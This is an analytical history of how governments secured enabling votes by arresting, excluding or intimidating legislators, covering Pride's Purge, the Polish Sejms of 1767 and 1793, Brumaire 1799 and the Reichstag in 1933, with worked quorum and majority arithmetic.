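# Coercion and Exclusion of Legislators to Secure Enabling Votes

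## What an enabling vote is and how its votes are counted

In an enabling vote, a legislature gives the executive some of its own powers or lifts a limit on what the executive may do. Most such delegations are routine. Parliaments let ministers set tariffs or run a new agency, usually on one subject, and keep the right to take the power back. This report is concerned with votes that let a government make law by decree on many subjects, sometimes against the constitution, and leave the legislature little means of undoing the decision. The best known is the German Reichstag's vote of 23 March 1933, which gave Hitler's government such powers for four years.

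Governments and armies have often wanted enabling votes from assemblies that would not freely grant them. To get the votes, they have arrested members or stripped them of their seats, surrounded the chamber with armed men, and rewritten the rules on who counts as present. Exclusion means keeping an elected member from voting, whether by arrest, exile, suspension, loss of seat or being barred from the chamber. A rump is the assembly that remains after members have been excluded.

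### Why a ruler with soldiers still wants a vote

Soldiers can quickly clear a legislature, but they cannot run tax offices or courts, so a ruler still needs officials and judges. An official who receives a decree backed by a recorded majority can carry it out as ordinary work. Without the vote, the same official has to decide whether to take part in a coup, and some will refuse or stall. Similarly, judges ruling on a decree look for the authority behind it, and a statute passed with the required number of votes provides that authority, however those votes were obtained.

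Madeleine Rogers's *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, collects recent evidence of how much governments value the legal form. Manipulating parliamentary procedure lets them weaken democracy "while maintaining legality", with less political damage to themselves than breaking a statute and often less risk of a challenge. These elected governments mostly work without troops, so the evidence applies only indirectly to someone who has an army. In *Abdication and political collapse*, published by Politika, the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff discusses a closer case. He writes that the Nazi leaders used legal means for revolutionary ends, and that Hitler had said as much in court in 1930.

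After an open coup, other governments have to decide whether to recognise the new rulers. A vote that transfers power within the constitution spares them that decision, and embassies and treaties continue as before. But foreign governments can still examine how the vote was obtained, and avoiding the question of recognition is probably the weakest of the motives for securing one.

A vote also divides the ruler's opponents. Ermakoff writes that a threatened group can break apart, give in or resist, and a roll call forces every party to choose publicly on the same day. Members who give in then have a record to defend, and they tend to find reasons for it afterwards. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2016), which discusses Ermakoff's book on the subject, treats their surrender as a puzzle of collective political suicide: why would a constitutional body pass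 a law that cedes all its power to somebody else?

In moral terms, a vote taken at gunpoint is surely worthless as consent, and everybody knows it. But an official looking for a justification needs only a recorded majority that meets the constitutional threshold. Threats do not reliably produce one (some parties vote no under the heaviest pressure, as Ermakoff points out), so rulers have also manipulated the arithmetic of the majority.

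### A majority of what?

A voting rule has two parts, a share and a base. The share may be more than half or a supermajority, meaning a larger fraction such as two thirds or three fifths. The base is the number that the share is a fraction of. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, compares a rule that gives only the share to the unfinished phrase "three multiplied by".

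A voting threshold is usually a share of the votes cast, the members present, or all members. Alabama's constitution requires "a majority of each house" to vote for a bill, and Vermeule quotes a state supreme court judge who set out three ways to read that phrase. Suppose only 53 members of the 105-seat lower house attend, the minimum for a quorum. The bill could need 53 votes if the majority is of all members, or 27 if it is of those present. If only votes cast count, it could pass with 10 votes for, 5 against and 38 members not voting.

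The economists Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, write the rules out formally. A member can do four things: vote yes, vote no, abstain in the chamber, or stay at home. If q is the required share, a bill passes when

- yes > q × (yes + no), with votes cast as the base;
- yes > q × (yes + no + abstaining), with members present as the base;
- yes > q × (yes + no + abstaining + at home), with all members as the base.

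An opponent's absence lowers the number of yes votes needed if the required majority is calculated from members present or votes cast. If it is calculated from all members, absence has the same effect as a no vote. Abstaining in the chamber has the same effect as absence if the majority is calculated from votes cast, and the same effect as a no vote if it is calculated from members present.

Vermeule argues that the choice of base often matters more than the choice of share. For example, if 51 members of a 100-member body attend and all of them vote, a simple majority of votes cast is 26. Raising the share to two thirds increases the requirement only to 34, while keeping the simple majority but making all members the base increases it to 51. Two thirds of all members is 67.

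A quorum is a separate requirement that a minimum number of members be present for a vote to be valid, however they vote. It is meant to stop a handful of members from deciding for everyone. But an opponent who attends and votes no helps to fill the quorum, and so may do better by staying away, as Laruelle and Valenciano show in detail. In 2003, 51 members temporarily paralysed a 150-seat chamber in Texas this way, because its quorum was 100. James Madison had warned in *Federalist* 58, which Legislative Procedure's *A Brief History of Legislative Quorums* quotes, that a quorum above a simple majority would give power to any minority willing to walk out. The problem does not arise when the share of yes votes required is measured against all members and is at least as large as the quorum, because any bill with enough yes votes to pass then has enough members present to fill the quorum.

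### Where a vote can be attacked

Anyone who wants to force a bill through can influence who is a member, who is present, how members vote, or how the votes are counted.

Membership must be settled first, because the quorum and the base may both depend on it. A court or electoral body can annul a seat, and a government can exploit the gap between winning a seat and taking it up. Rogers reports that a 2017 change in Türkiye tied parliamentary immunity to the oath of office, which members must take in person, so a candidate elected while in prison has no immunity and cannot leave to take the oath.

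An attack on presence can keep legislators out of the chamber without removing them from office. Arrest is the most direct method, and many constitutions guard against it, usually with an exception. Latvia's forbids the arrest of a member without parliament's consent unless the member is caught committing a crime, which gives whoever makes the arrest considerable discretion. Suspending members for disorder also keeps them out, without involving the police. An attack on presence can also take the form of compelled attendance. If opponents are trying to break the quorum, the government needs some of them in the room, willing or not.

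Threats and bribes influence how members choose. The base matters here too, for a reason that Vermeule develops for interest groups but that applies at least as well to armed men. Where the base is all members, an opponent can help defeat a bill by staying away, and the absence gives him some protection because it is ambiguous: he may simply be ill. Jeremy Bentham, whom Vermeule quotes, thought this protection dishonourable. Where the base is votes cast or members present, a frightened opponent who stays at home helps the bill, unless enough others do the same to break the quorum.

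The count itself can be manipulated in several ways. The majority usually writes the standing orders, so a supermajority requirement may rest on rules that a bare majority can change. A presiding officer can repeat a vote after an unwelcome result, as Rogers notes has happened in Poland, or decide after the vote which members count towards the total from which the majority is calculated. In the Philippine Senate in 2004, nine senators voted for a resolution, none voted against and nine abstained. The Senate president declared a tie, and the resolution failed.

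Election theory has terms for some of these tactics. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) separates bribery, in which an outsider changes how people vote, from control, in which the chair changes who takes part. Control remains the standard term for attacks by whoever oversees the vote, as in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026). *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) applies the idea to parliaments, where "deleting" a voter means persuading a member to abstain, though arresting the member is more reliable. Much of this research is about how hard such attacks are to compute, on the theory that difficulty is a defence. That defence is missing when members vote yes or no on a single bill, because simple arithmetic shows how many votes must be changed or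 removed.

### A chamber of 100

In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, a bill needs the votes of two thirds of those present, and the quorum is 67. These rules resemble Latvia's for constitutional amendments. Its parliament has 100 seats and, according to the text in Constitute Project's *Latvia 1922 (reinst. 1991, rev. 2018)*, amends the constitution by two thirds of those present, with at least two thirds of the members taking part. In the hypothetical chamber, 55 members favour the bill and 45 oppose it. If everyone attends, the bill needs 67 votes and fails by 12.

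How many opponents must the government exclude? Let N be the number of members, Y the number of supporters and t the required share. With x opponents gone, N − x members remain, and the bill passes if Y is at least t × (N − x). Rearranged, this says that x must be at least

N − Y/t,

rounded up, since members come in whole numbers. Here Y/t is 55 divided by two thirds, or 82.5, and 100 − 82.5 is 17.5. The government must exclude 18. That leaves 82 members, two thirds of 82 is 54.67, and 55 votes suffice. With only 17 gone, 83 remain, the bill needs 56, and it fails by one vote.

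The formula assumes that every legislator who is not excluded attends and that every supporter votes in favour. It applies to rules that require "at least" a given share. If the rule requires "more than" that share and the formula gives a whole number, the government needs to exclude one more legislator.

So 18 arrests turn a clear defeat into a victory by 55 to 27. The 27 opponents still in the chamber have a better move than voting no, however. If they all walk out, only 55 members remain, the quorum fails, and there is no valid vote. The whole range looks like this:

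| Opponents absent | Members present | Yes votes needed | Result with 55 in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 | Fails |
| 17 | 83 | 56 | Fails |
| 18 | 82 | 55 | Passes |
| 33 | 67 | 45 | Passes |
| 34 | 66 | – | No quorum |
| 45 | 55 | – | No quorum |

The government therefore needs between 18 and 33 opponents to be absent, whether in prison or at home. The bill fails if fewer are absent, and the chamber lacks a quorum if more are. Once 18 have been excluded, the remaining 27 can break the quorum only if at least 16 of them leave. If 12 stay, out of principle or because guards have locked the doors, the bill passes.

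The walkout works only because the 55 supporters cannot meet the quorum alone. Had the quorum been 51, the government would have won 55 to 0 if all 45 opponents had walked out. Even with a quorum of 67, the government can defeat the walkout if a simple majority can change the standing orders. Before anyone leaves, the 55 supporters can pass a rule that members who leave without permission count as present. When the 27 opponents then walk out, the quorum is met at 82, and 55 votes are still just over two thirds of that number.

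Intimidating an opponent into voting yes helps the government more than excluding one. Under a two-thirds rule, each opponent who switches to yes reduces the number of exclusions needed by one and a half, because Y rises by one and the formula divides Y by two thirds. If the government excludes no one, it needs 12 switches to pass the bill. If 6 opponents switch, it needs only 9 exclusions, and the bill passes with 61 votes out of 91.

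If the base is all 100 members, the bill needs 67 votes regardless of how many members attend. Excluding 18 opponents, or even all 45, gains the government nothing. It has to make 12 opponents come to the chamber and vote yes. Latvia's constitution uses this base for removing the president, so its 100 legislators work under both rules.

But this protection holds only while the excluded members still count as members. If the government annuls 18 seats instead of arresting the people who hold them, and nobody fills the vacancies, the chamber may count as having 82 members. Two thirds of 82, rounded up, is 55, exactly the number of supporters. A quorum of two thirds of the membership also falls to 55, so a walkout no longer stops the vote.

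Measuring a vote against the full membership also has a drawback, because every empty seat counts against the side that needs yes votes. This helps the legislature when the government must win approval for its powers, but hurts it when the legislature must assemble a majority to stop a use of force already under way.

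## Purged and encircled assemblies in England, Poland and France, 1648 to 1799

### England: Pride's Purge, December 1648

By the autumn of 1648, Parliament's forces had beaten Charles I in two civil wars and held him prisoner on the Isle of Wight. A majority in the House of Commons still hoped to restore him under a treaty, but the officers of Parliament's New Model Army wanted to put him on trial. On 20 November they sent Parliament a Remonstrance demanding justice against the king and a speedy end to the sitting Parliament. *No deal* (Larminie, 2018) follows the next two weeks closely. The Commons kept debating the treaty. On 1 December the army moved the king to a castle on the mainland, and on 2 December its troops marched to London.

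With the troops nearby, the Commons sat through the night of 4 December and accepted the king's answers as a basis for peace. The count of 129 to 83 in the Journal of the House of Commons, its official record, comes from a division on whether to put the question. The main motion then passed without a count. *Dissenters to the 5 December 1648 Vote to continue negotiations* (Roberts, 2023) instead gives the figures as the vote on the treaty itself.

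The next morning Colonel Thomas Pride stood on the stairs to the chamber with a list that the army had drawn up overnight. He and Lord Grey of Groby identified members as they arrived, and let them through or turned them back. The soldiers arrested 45. Estimates of how many others they kept out vary. UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge, 'the Rump' and regicide* gives 186, which with the arrests makes 231, the total in David Underdown's history of the purge. *Members excluded at Pride's Purge, December 1648* (2023), an appendix to the History of Parliament's volumes on the period, lowers that total to 209. The army's lists have not survived, and the writers who published lists at the time were hostile to the soldiers.

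*Membership, attendance and allegiance* (1974), the first chapter of Blair Worden's history of the Rump, gives a much lower figure for forcible exclusion, about 110, but a higher one for total absences. Of roughly 470 members qualified to sit, about 270 never returned after the purge. Some had stopped attending long before, and others stayed away in disgust or because they thought trying to enter would be useless or dangerous. Nearly 100 more stayed away until February 1649, after the king's execution. By these figures, only about 100 members were left to sit between the purge and February.

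The army removed far more members than it needed to reverse the vote of 5 December. The Commons decided by a majority of those voting, so excluding 47 of the 129 members on the winning side would have reversed the result of 129 to 83. But fewer than half of the qualified members had voted, and nobody could be sure which of the others might attend the next division. To win every vote for months, the army had to exclude likely opponents as well as known ones.

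The quorum of the House of Commons was too low for members who stayed away in protest to stop business. In January 1641 the House had declared it a constant rule that the Speaker should not take the chair until at least 40 members were present. The House had 507 seats at the time, according to UK Parliament's *Changes in representation in the Commons*, so the quorum was under 8 per cent of seats. Pride could have removed 430 of the 470 members and still left enough for a valid sitting.

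The members who got past the soldiers at first tried to recover their colleagues. According to the House of Commons Journal for 6 December, they sent the Serjeant at Arms, the officer who enforces the House's orders, to fetch the detained members. The prisoners seemed willing to come, but an army officer said that he could not release them until he had his own orders. The House continued its business while they were held. It received a delegation from the army, heard its proposals for the "speedy Prosecution of Justice", and asked a committee to discuss the prisoners with the general.

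A week later, on 13 December, the purged House began to undo the treaty by repealing the 2 August vote that had authorised negotiations with the king and annulling the vote of 5 December. On 4 January 1649 it agreed the final amendments to an ordinance for a court to try him. The House of Commons Journal for that day also contains an order to shut the door and forbid members to leave. The clerk noted no reason for the order, which helped keep the debate secret and ruled out a walkout.

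Behind the closed door, the members passed three resolutions without a recorded division. They declared that the people were the origin of all just power, that the Commons held the supreme power because it represented them, and that whatever the Commons enacted was law even without the consent of the king and the House of Lords. The army needed the third resolution because the Lords had refused to agree to the trial. On 6 January the Commons alone passed the act for the trial. The king was dead by the end of the month. Liberty Fund's *1649* recounts that on 6 February the Commons resolved, without a division, to abolish the Lords.

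After soldiers had decided which members could vote, the Commons used these votes to change whose consent the law required. About 100 members, a fifth of those qualified in early December, were available to vote. These were not quite enabling votes, because the Commons took the new powers for itself instead of handing them to an executive.

The army sought a vote from this Parliament even though it had called for an end to it only weeks before. Edmund Ludlow, an officer and member of Parliament who supported the purge, explained his own reasons in his memoirs, which Larminie quotes. He thought "a good cause and a good sword" were authority enough, but he wanted to bring the king to justice "in so regular a way" as possible and believed this could be done only by excluding the obstructive members. The process was still irregular in some respects, as the Commons passed the resolutions of 4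 January while waiting to read the army's explanation for the missing members.

### Poland: the Sejms of 1767 and 1793

In the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could normally block a decision. This rule, the liberum veto, made it easy for a foreign power to stop Polish laws but hard for it to get any passed. Nobles could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a league with a political purpose, because a Sejm that sat under one decided by majority. Nikolai Repnin, the Russian ambassador, organised a confederation at Radom in June 1767 with the backing of the Russian army, and the Sejm that met in Warsaw that autumn sat under it and decided by majority.

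Russia wanted political rights for Orthodox and Protestant nobles and a treaty making it the guarantor of Poland's constitution. Kajetan Sołtyk, the bishop of Kraków, led the resistance. On the night of 13 October, Russian soldiers seized him, Józef Załuski, the bishop of Kiev, the senator Wacław Rzewuski, and Rzewuski's son Seweryn, a deputy. They took the four to Kaluga in Russia and held them there for more than five years.

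Removing four men made little difference to a majority. Its main effect was to show the remaining members that neither a bishop's rank nor a seat in the Senate would protect them from Repnin. Within days the Sejm gave a commission full powers to settle terms with him, and adjourned. The commission worked through the winter, and early in 1768 the Sejm reassembled to approve a finished treaty and a set of fundamental laws that included the liberum veto. Repnin had suspended this unanimity rule until a majority could entrench it, so that later reformers would find it hard to undo his work.

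The commission suited Repnin better than the full Sejm because he had fewer people to watch and persuade, and because the terms were already fixed by the time the other members voted. A deputy who disliked one article could no longer try to amend it without risking the whole settlement while Russian troops were still in the country.

Russia won a war against Poland in 1792, and by 1793 it had agreed with Prussia that each would take large parts of the Commonwealth, in what became known as the Second Partition. Russia called a Sejm to Grodno, in the Lithuanian half of the state, to ratify the losses. The session opened on 17 June. Bribes and threats secured the treaty with Russia during the summer, but many deputies held out against the one with Prussia.

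On 23 September the Russian ambassador, Jakob Sievers, used troops and cannon to surround the castle where the Sejm met, and had some of the most outspoken deputies arrested. The others refused to do any business. Since the soldiers would not let them leave, they sat in silence well into the night. Eventually Józef Ankwicz, a deputy working with the Russians, argued that silence meant consent. The marshal of the Sejm, its presiding officer, asked three times whether the chamber authorised the signing of the treaty. Nobody answered, and he declared the motion carried.

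The marshal took the deputies' silence as support, although they had meant it as a refusal, so no deputy had to be frightened into voting yes. Anyone who wanted to defeat the motion now had to be the first to speak, in a guarded room, the day after soldiers had taken colleagues away for speaking. Frightened deputies who stayed silent could also excuse themselves afterwards by saying they had never voted for the partition.

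### France: the councils at Saint-Cloud, November 1799

France's constitution of 1795 created two legislative councils and an executive of five directors. The Council of Five Hundred proposed laws, and the smaller Council of Ancients accepted or rejected them. In 1799 one of the directors, Emmanuel Sieyès, planned with General Napoleon Bonaparte to replace this system of government, and they wanted both councils to vote for the change.

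Sieyès and Bonaparte first had to get the councils out of Paris. Crowds had twice invaded the national assembly there in the spring of 1795, and the constitution adopted later that year allowed the Ancients to move the legislature to another town by irrevocable decree. The rule offered legislators a refuge from threatening crowds, but Sieyès and Bonaparte used it to take them away from a crowd that might have defended them. According to Napoleon-Empire's *18 Brumaire Year VIII (November 9, 1799)*, the aim was to put the councils out of reach of any popular movement. They chose the palace of Saint-Cloud, west of the city.

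The Ancients passed the decree early on 18 Brumaire (9 November), officially because of a conspiracy. Archontology describes them as convinced that the Jacobins, the radical republicans, were plotting. But the official minutes, which Lombard de Langres printed soon after the event in *Le dix-huit Brumaire*, show that some of them had doubts. When the Ancients met at Saint-Cloud the next day, several members complained that they had never received a summons to the previous day's sitting. One lived in the same house as a colleague whose letter had arrived. They asked to hear the evidence for the plot, in secret session if necessary. A member of the committee responsible replied that every letter had gone out, and that it was too dangerous to explain even in secret session. Another speaker pointed out that enough members had been present, and that the decree was irrevocable in any case.

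The move had uses besides escaping the Parisians. The constitution forbade the councils to debate in the capital once the decree had passed. When the Five Hundred assembled at noon on the 18th, their president, Bonaparte's brother Lucien, read out the decree and closed the sitting, so the larger council lost a day in which it might have organised. The decree also gave Bonaparte command of every soldier in the Paris region, including the legislature's own guard. The articles the Ancients cited for the decree dealt with where the legislature sat and did not mention appointing generals.

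On the afternoon of 19 Brumaire the Five Hundred met in the palace orangery and insisted on swearing a fresh oath to the constitution, one member at a time. When Bonaparte walked in, deputies shouted "down with the dictator" and called for the council to declare him an outlaw. Grenadiers hurried him out and later came back for Lucien, and then more troops entered and cleared the room. According to the minutes, deputies had attacked the general with daggers and pistols, but Lucien signed those minutes, so they are weak evidence on this point. The minutes also contain an ingenious legal justification for clearing the room: most of the honest members had already left in fear, so "the council no longer exists", and the soldiers dispersed only a gathering of assassins.

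The Ancients, in another wing, then tried to act alone. A deputy from the Five Hundred told them that armed men had broken up his council, but Lucien contradicted him. When a third member of the Five Hundred prepared to speak, the Ancients resolved to hear only their own members. Their spokesman argued that the Ancients were now the entire national representation, and they decreed a provisional executive of three, "given the withdrawal" of the other council.

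By then Bonaparte had the troops, the building and a favourable vote. His supporters still wanted a resolution from the Five Hundred, because the constitution did not allow the Ancients to initiate legislation. *La France sous le Consulat* describes the victors as hurrying to make what they had done look legal. At nine that evening a remnant of the Five Hundred met again in the orangery with Lucien in the chair. The minutes call this remnant "the majority" of the council, but *La France sous le Consulat* puts it at about fifty, when the constitution required 200. Lucien's secretaries recorded a roll-call result in the afternoon but none in the evening.

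The remaining deputies first thanked the soldiers who had emptied the room. They then passed a law that abolished the Directory and gave all its powers to three consuls, Bonaparte, Sieyès and Roger Ducos. The same law removed 61 named deputies from their seats for "excesses", chiefly during that day's sitting. It also suspended both councils until 20 February 1800 and left urgent matters of law, finance and police to two commissions of 25 legislators each, which could act only on a proposal from the consuls. Members of the suspended councils kept their pay and were invited to take government jobs without giving up their seats.

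The law could have passed that night without unseating any of the 61 deputies, because soldiers had already driven out the opposition. The expulsions were meant to keep them out when the councils returned, but the councils never met again because a new constitution replaced them in December.

The law went to the Ancients, who approved it and cancelled their own earlier decree. One member asked them to hear the 61 before expelling them. Another said that he would vote no, because the constitution forbade the legislature to delegate its work and the law delegated it to the two commissions, but that he would respect the majority's decision. The sitting ended at five in the morning.

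Earlier purges had made the coup easier to defend. When someone among the Ancients reminded Bonaparte of the constitution that afternoon, he answered that they had broken it themselves three times. The first was in September 1797, when the directors used troops to remove elected royalists from the councils. One of the Ancients said the directors had forced about 150 colleagues from their seats, which he cited as a reason to abolish the Directory. He also opposed renewing the oath to the constitution.

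### How the devices differ

The purge worked under the English rules because the hundred or so members who stayed could still pass resolutions in proper form. It would have been useless if the rules had required a majority of all 470 qualified members, or 236 votes.

The fifty members at Bonaparte's evening session were a quarter of the quorum, so they were not a council under any reading of the rules. Reconvening a remnant works only if the people entitled to count the members present choose not to, and that night those people were Lucien and his secretaries. A session without a quorum is easier to challenge afterwards than a purge that leaves one, provided that some court or rival assembly can still hear the challenge.

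Moving an assembly to another venue takes effect before anyone votes and requires no false count. The move was lawful in France, and members who travel to the new venue help to legitimise the move by arriving. Members of the Council of Ancients who wanted reasons for the move had to ask for them at Saint-Cloud, among Bonaparte's troops.

A frightened assembly that delegates to a commission can give up control over the terms of a measure before voting on it. Repnin still needed the Sejm to ratify his treaty, but the French commissions could make urgent laws without going back to the councils. Their powers were therefore closer to those granted by the full enabling votes of the twentieth century.

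Of these devices, counting silence as consent requires the least from members, who only have to stay in the room. It is also the easiest to block, because a rule that each yes must come from a named member in a roll call would prevent it. Under such a rule, Sievers would have had to find deputies willing to put their names to the partition.

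## Germany from January to March 1933: the arrests and the attendance rule

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, and that afternoon his cabinet discussed how to get an enabling act from the Reichstag, the elected chamber of parliament. Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, an edition of the documents behind the act, counts six earlier enabling acts between 1919 and 1923. Those of 1923 let the government issue decrees during the occupation of the Ruhr and the great inflation. The jurist Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, shows that Hitler's ministers began from the 1923 acts but went further. They wanted to pass full statutes without the Reichstag for four years, including statutes that departed from the constitution. The bill therefore had to pass as a constitutional amendment.

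### Article 76 and the new Reichstag

Article 76 of the Weimar Constitution required at least two thirds of the Reichstag's legal membership to be present for a vote on an amendment, and at least two thirds of those present to vote yes. The election of 5 March 1933 filled 647 seats, so the quorum was 432.

| Party | Seats |
|---|---|
| Nazi Party | 288 |
| German National People's Party and allies | 52 |
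| Centre (Catholic) | 73 |
| Bavarian People's Party (Catholic) | 19 |
| Five small parties | 14 |
| Social Democrats | 120 |
| Communists | 81 |

The Nazis governed in coalition with the German Nationals, and together they had 340 seats. That was enough to pass ordinary laws, but with every member present it was 92 votes short of the two thirds the enabling bill needed. If attendance fell to 510, the coalition's 340 votes would be enough. The quorum allowed attendance to fall as far as 432, at which point the bill would need 288 votes, the number of Nazi deputies. The coalition could therefore pass the bill without any other party if between 137 and 215 members were absent. Keeping out the 81 Communists provided more than half of the minimum 137 absences.

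But by shutting out one opposition party, the government had also made it easier for the others to break the quorum, because the exclusion used up 81 of the 215 absences the quorum allowed. If all 120 Social Democrats had boycotted the session, 446 members would have remained, 14 above the quorum. As Schneider points out, the Bavarian People's Party could have stopped the vote by joining such a boycott, which would have left 427 members. A boycott by the Social Democrats and the Centre would have left 373.

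### Detention without charge

On 30 January Hitler told the cabinet that it might ban the Communist Party, cancel its seats and so gain a majority in the sitting Reichstag. He argued against this himself, because he feared a general strike and thought it impossible to ban the six million people behind the party. Alfred Hugenberg, the German Nationals' leader and economics minister, replied that without suppressing the Communists there would be no majority, "at any rate no two-thirds majority". The cabinet chose to hold new elections.

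The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February, six days before the election. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree whose stated purpose was defence against Communist violence. It suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice", including those on personal liberty, free speech and assembly.

A decree of 4 February had already allowed the police to hold people for up to three months, but only on suspicion of an offence and with a right of appeal to a local judge. According to Stadtarchiv Göttingen's *Schutzhaft*, the decree of 28 February removed these limits. The police could then hold people in "protective custody" without a charge or a hearing if an official considered their behaviour hostile to the state.

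Raithel and Strenge (2000), in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, cite an order of 3 March in which the Prussian interior ministry extended the decree beyond Communists to anyone who worked with them and supported their aims, even indirectly. The SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, took part in the arrests as an auxiliary police. *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutz von Volk und Staat* (German History in Documents and Images, 1933) reports that thousands of Communists and Social Democrats were arrested.

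The government still needed the Reichstag's vote. Its decrees depended on the president's emergency powers, and the Reichstag could in theory demand the repeal of any decree. Raithel and Strenge explain that an enabling act would free ministers from both constraints.

Ernst Torgler, who led the Communist deputies, left the Reichstag 20 minutes before the fire broke out. Grashoff's *Reichstagsbrand* recounts that Torgler went to the police on the morning of 28 February to prove his innocence, and became the main suspect. On 7 March Hitler told the cabinet that the Communist deputies would miss the opening of the Reichstag because they were in custody. Two days later Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, joked in a speech that urgent and more useful work would keep them away, and that they would have the chance to get used to such work in concentration camps. Schneider writes that Hitler was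 exaggerating somewhat, since the police had arrested a large part but not all of the 81 Communist deputies, but that none of the 81 took a seat.

Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were absent from the vote on 23 March. Morsey writes that they were under arrest or had left the country. The official roll marks 11 of them as "ill" and has only a dash beside the names of the other 15.

Article 37 of the constitution gave deputies more protection from arrest than other citizens had, but only while the Reichstag was in session. It forbade the arrest of a member without the Reichstag's consent, unless the police made the arrest during the offence or by the end of the following day. It required the same consent for any other detention that kept a member from doing a deputy's work. The decree did not suspend Article 37, which was not among the seven articles the president could suspend. But Hindenburg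 had dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, and many of the arrests happened before the new one opened on 21 March.

Under Article 37, the Reichstag could demand that a detained member be released for the length of the session. Because this right belonged to the chamber rather than the prisoner, a hostile majority could leave it unused.

On 21 March Rudolf Breitscheid and his Social Democratic colleagues moved in the Reichstag for the immediate release of ten named deputies. The Centre's executive had discussed the detained Social Democrats the day before. According to its minutes, the prisoners should not simply go free, and the Centre had to avoid any appearance of sympathy with them if they were found to have taken part in Communist plots. The Reichstag's committee on procedure rejected the motion on 22 March.

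When the full house took up the motion on 23 March, Johannes Bell said the Centre would have voted to free members in protective custody, but not those facing criminal proceedings. The party did not know which of the ten were in each group. Bell had asked the committee to get this information from the government, but only the Bavarian People's Party had supported him, and even the Social Democrats had not. The Centre therefore abstained, and the motion failed.

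Bell's distinction would have been reasonable in an ordinary immunity case, but here it made the prisoners' release depend on information from the government holding them. The abstention did not decide the result, because with the Communists gone, all the other parties outside the coalition together held 226 seats to the coalition's 340.

### The cabinet's arithmetic

Hermann Göring was both a minister and president of the Reichstag, its presiding officer. On 7 March he told the cabinet that he was sure of a two-thirds majority but was concerned about a walkout. He proposed that deputies who left a sitting to deny it a quorum should lose their free rail passes and allowances for the whole parliamentary term, and he offered to prepare a change to the rules of procedure. He held that deputies had a duty to exercise their mandate and so could not be absent without an excuse. He also suggested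 telling the Centre that all its civil servants would lose their posts unless it voted for the act.

On 15 March Frick said that 432 of the Reichstag's 647 members had to be present, or 378 of 566 if the Communists were not counted. But he thought it better to ban the party than to cancel its seats and, if necessary, to put people who still professed communism in labour camps. The minutes record no reason. Schneider notes that no law at the time allowed anyone to cancel the seats.

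Leaving out the Communists would not have solved the quorum problem anyway. It would have lowered the quorum to 378, so a boycott by the Social Democrats and the Bavarian People's Party would have failed, with 427 members remaining. But a boycott by the Social Democrats and the Centre would have left 373 members, five too few.

Göring suggested at the same meeting that the government could get its majority by sending some Social Democrats out of the hall. The English transcript of the Nuremberg trial reproduced in PHDN (1945) has "refusing admittance" to them, but the German minutes refer to ordering members out of the chamber, which a presiding officer might pass off as discipline.

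Schneider thinks Göring missed the point, since Frick was talking about the quorum and each ejection would have brought the chamber closer to losing it. The criticism is fair, but the suggestion did make sense as a way to reach two thirds of those present. With 566 members in the hall and only the coalition voting yes, ejecting 56 Social Democrats would have reduced attendance to 510, so 340 votes would have been enough. However, the remaining opponents could have left too, and if 79 of them had done so, the chamber would have lost its quorum.

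On 20 March Frick proposed to the cabinet that the Reichstag change its rules of procedure so that deputies who were absent without an excuse counted as present. Ministers then approved the text of the enabling bill, which Frick expected to take through all three readings on 23 March.

### How the attendance rule worked

The two coalition parties introduced the rule change on 21 March. It created a new rule, 2a, and added a third paragraph to rule 98, the quorum rule.

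Rule 2a applied to any member who missed a full sitting, a committee meeting or a vote without leave. It also applied to members who were ill but could still have attended. The president of the Reichstag could exclude such a member from the proceedings for up to 60 sitting days. He only had to announce the exclusion in the chamber and notify the member in writing.

Under rule 98(3), members who could be excluded under rule 2a also counted as present. As Schneider observes, this included members whom the president, Göring, had not excluded. It was enough that they were absent and he did not accept their excuse. Opponents who came to the building but refused to vote would also have counted as present, because rule 2a covered missed votes too.

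The same motion changed who presided over a new Reichstag until it elected a president. This had traditionally been the oldest member, but according to the index to the stenographic record in Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Geschäftsordnung* (2024), the motion gave the task to the president of the previous Reichstag, Göring. Party leaders had already agreed to this on 15 March. So a member of the government that wanted the bill would decide who had leave and whose illness was serious enough, and therefore how many people were present.

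If every Social Democrat and Centre deputy had stayed at home on 23 March, with the Communists also missing, 373 members would have been in the hall, too few for a quorum. Under the new rule, Göring could have refused to excuse the 193 who stayed at home and counted them as present, which would have raised the total to 566 and met the quorum despite the boycott.

The number of yes votes the bill would then have needed depends on whether the 193 absent members also counted as present for the majority. If they did, the bill needed two thirds of 566, or 378 votes, which was more than the 373 members in the hall could cast. If they counted only towards the quorum, it needed two thirds of 373, or 249 votes, and the coalition had 340. The wording of rule 98(3) does not settle the matter, but the index describes the provision as one for establishing the quorum. On that reading, the absent members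 would have helped the bill twice, by counting as present for the quorum and as absent for the majority. Any dispute would have gone first to Göring, as the presiding officer.

Read literally, the rule also covered the imprisoned Communists, since they too were absent without leave. Göring could have counted all 81 Communist deputies towards the quorum while the police kept them from voting.

### The objection and the adoption

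The committee on procedure debated the change on 22 March, and Franz Stöhr, a Nazi deputy, reported to the full house the next afternoon. The Social Democrats had argued that it was meant to prevent obstruction, and that obstruction was an accepted parliamentary weapon. Paul Löbe, a former president of the Reichstag, had said that counting absent members as present was meant to make obstruction useless if it happened anyway. Stöhr freely admitted that the rule was meant to kill any obstruction at the outset, and said this was morally justified.

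This was awkward because the Nazis and the German Nationals had themselves obstructed the Reichstag in early 1931. Stöhr replied that obstruction had been a moral duty for the Nazis then, but that obstructing the present government would be a gross breach of duty. He also assured members that the president would grant leave generously.

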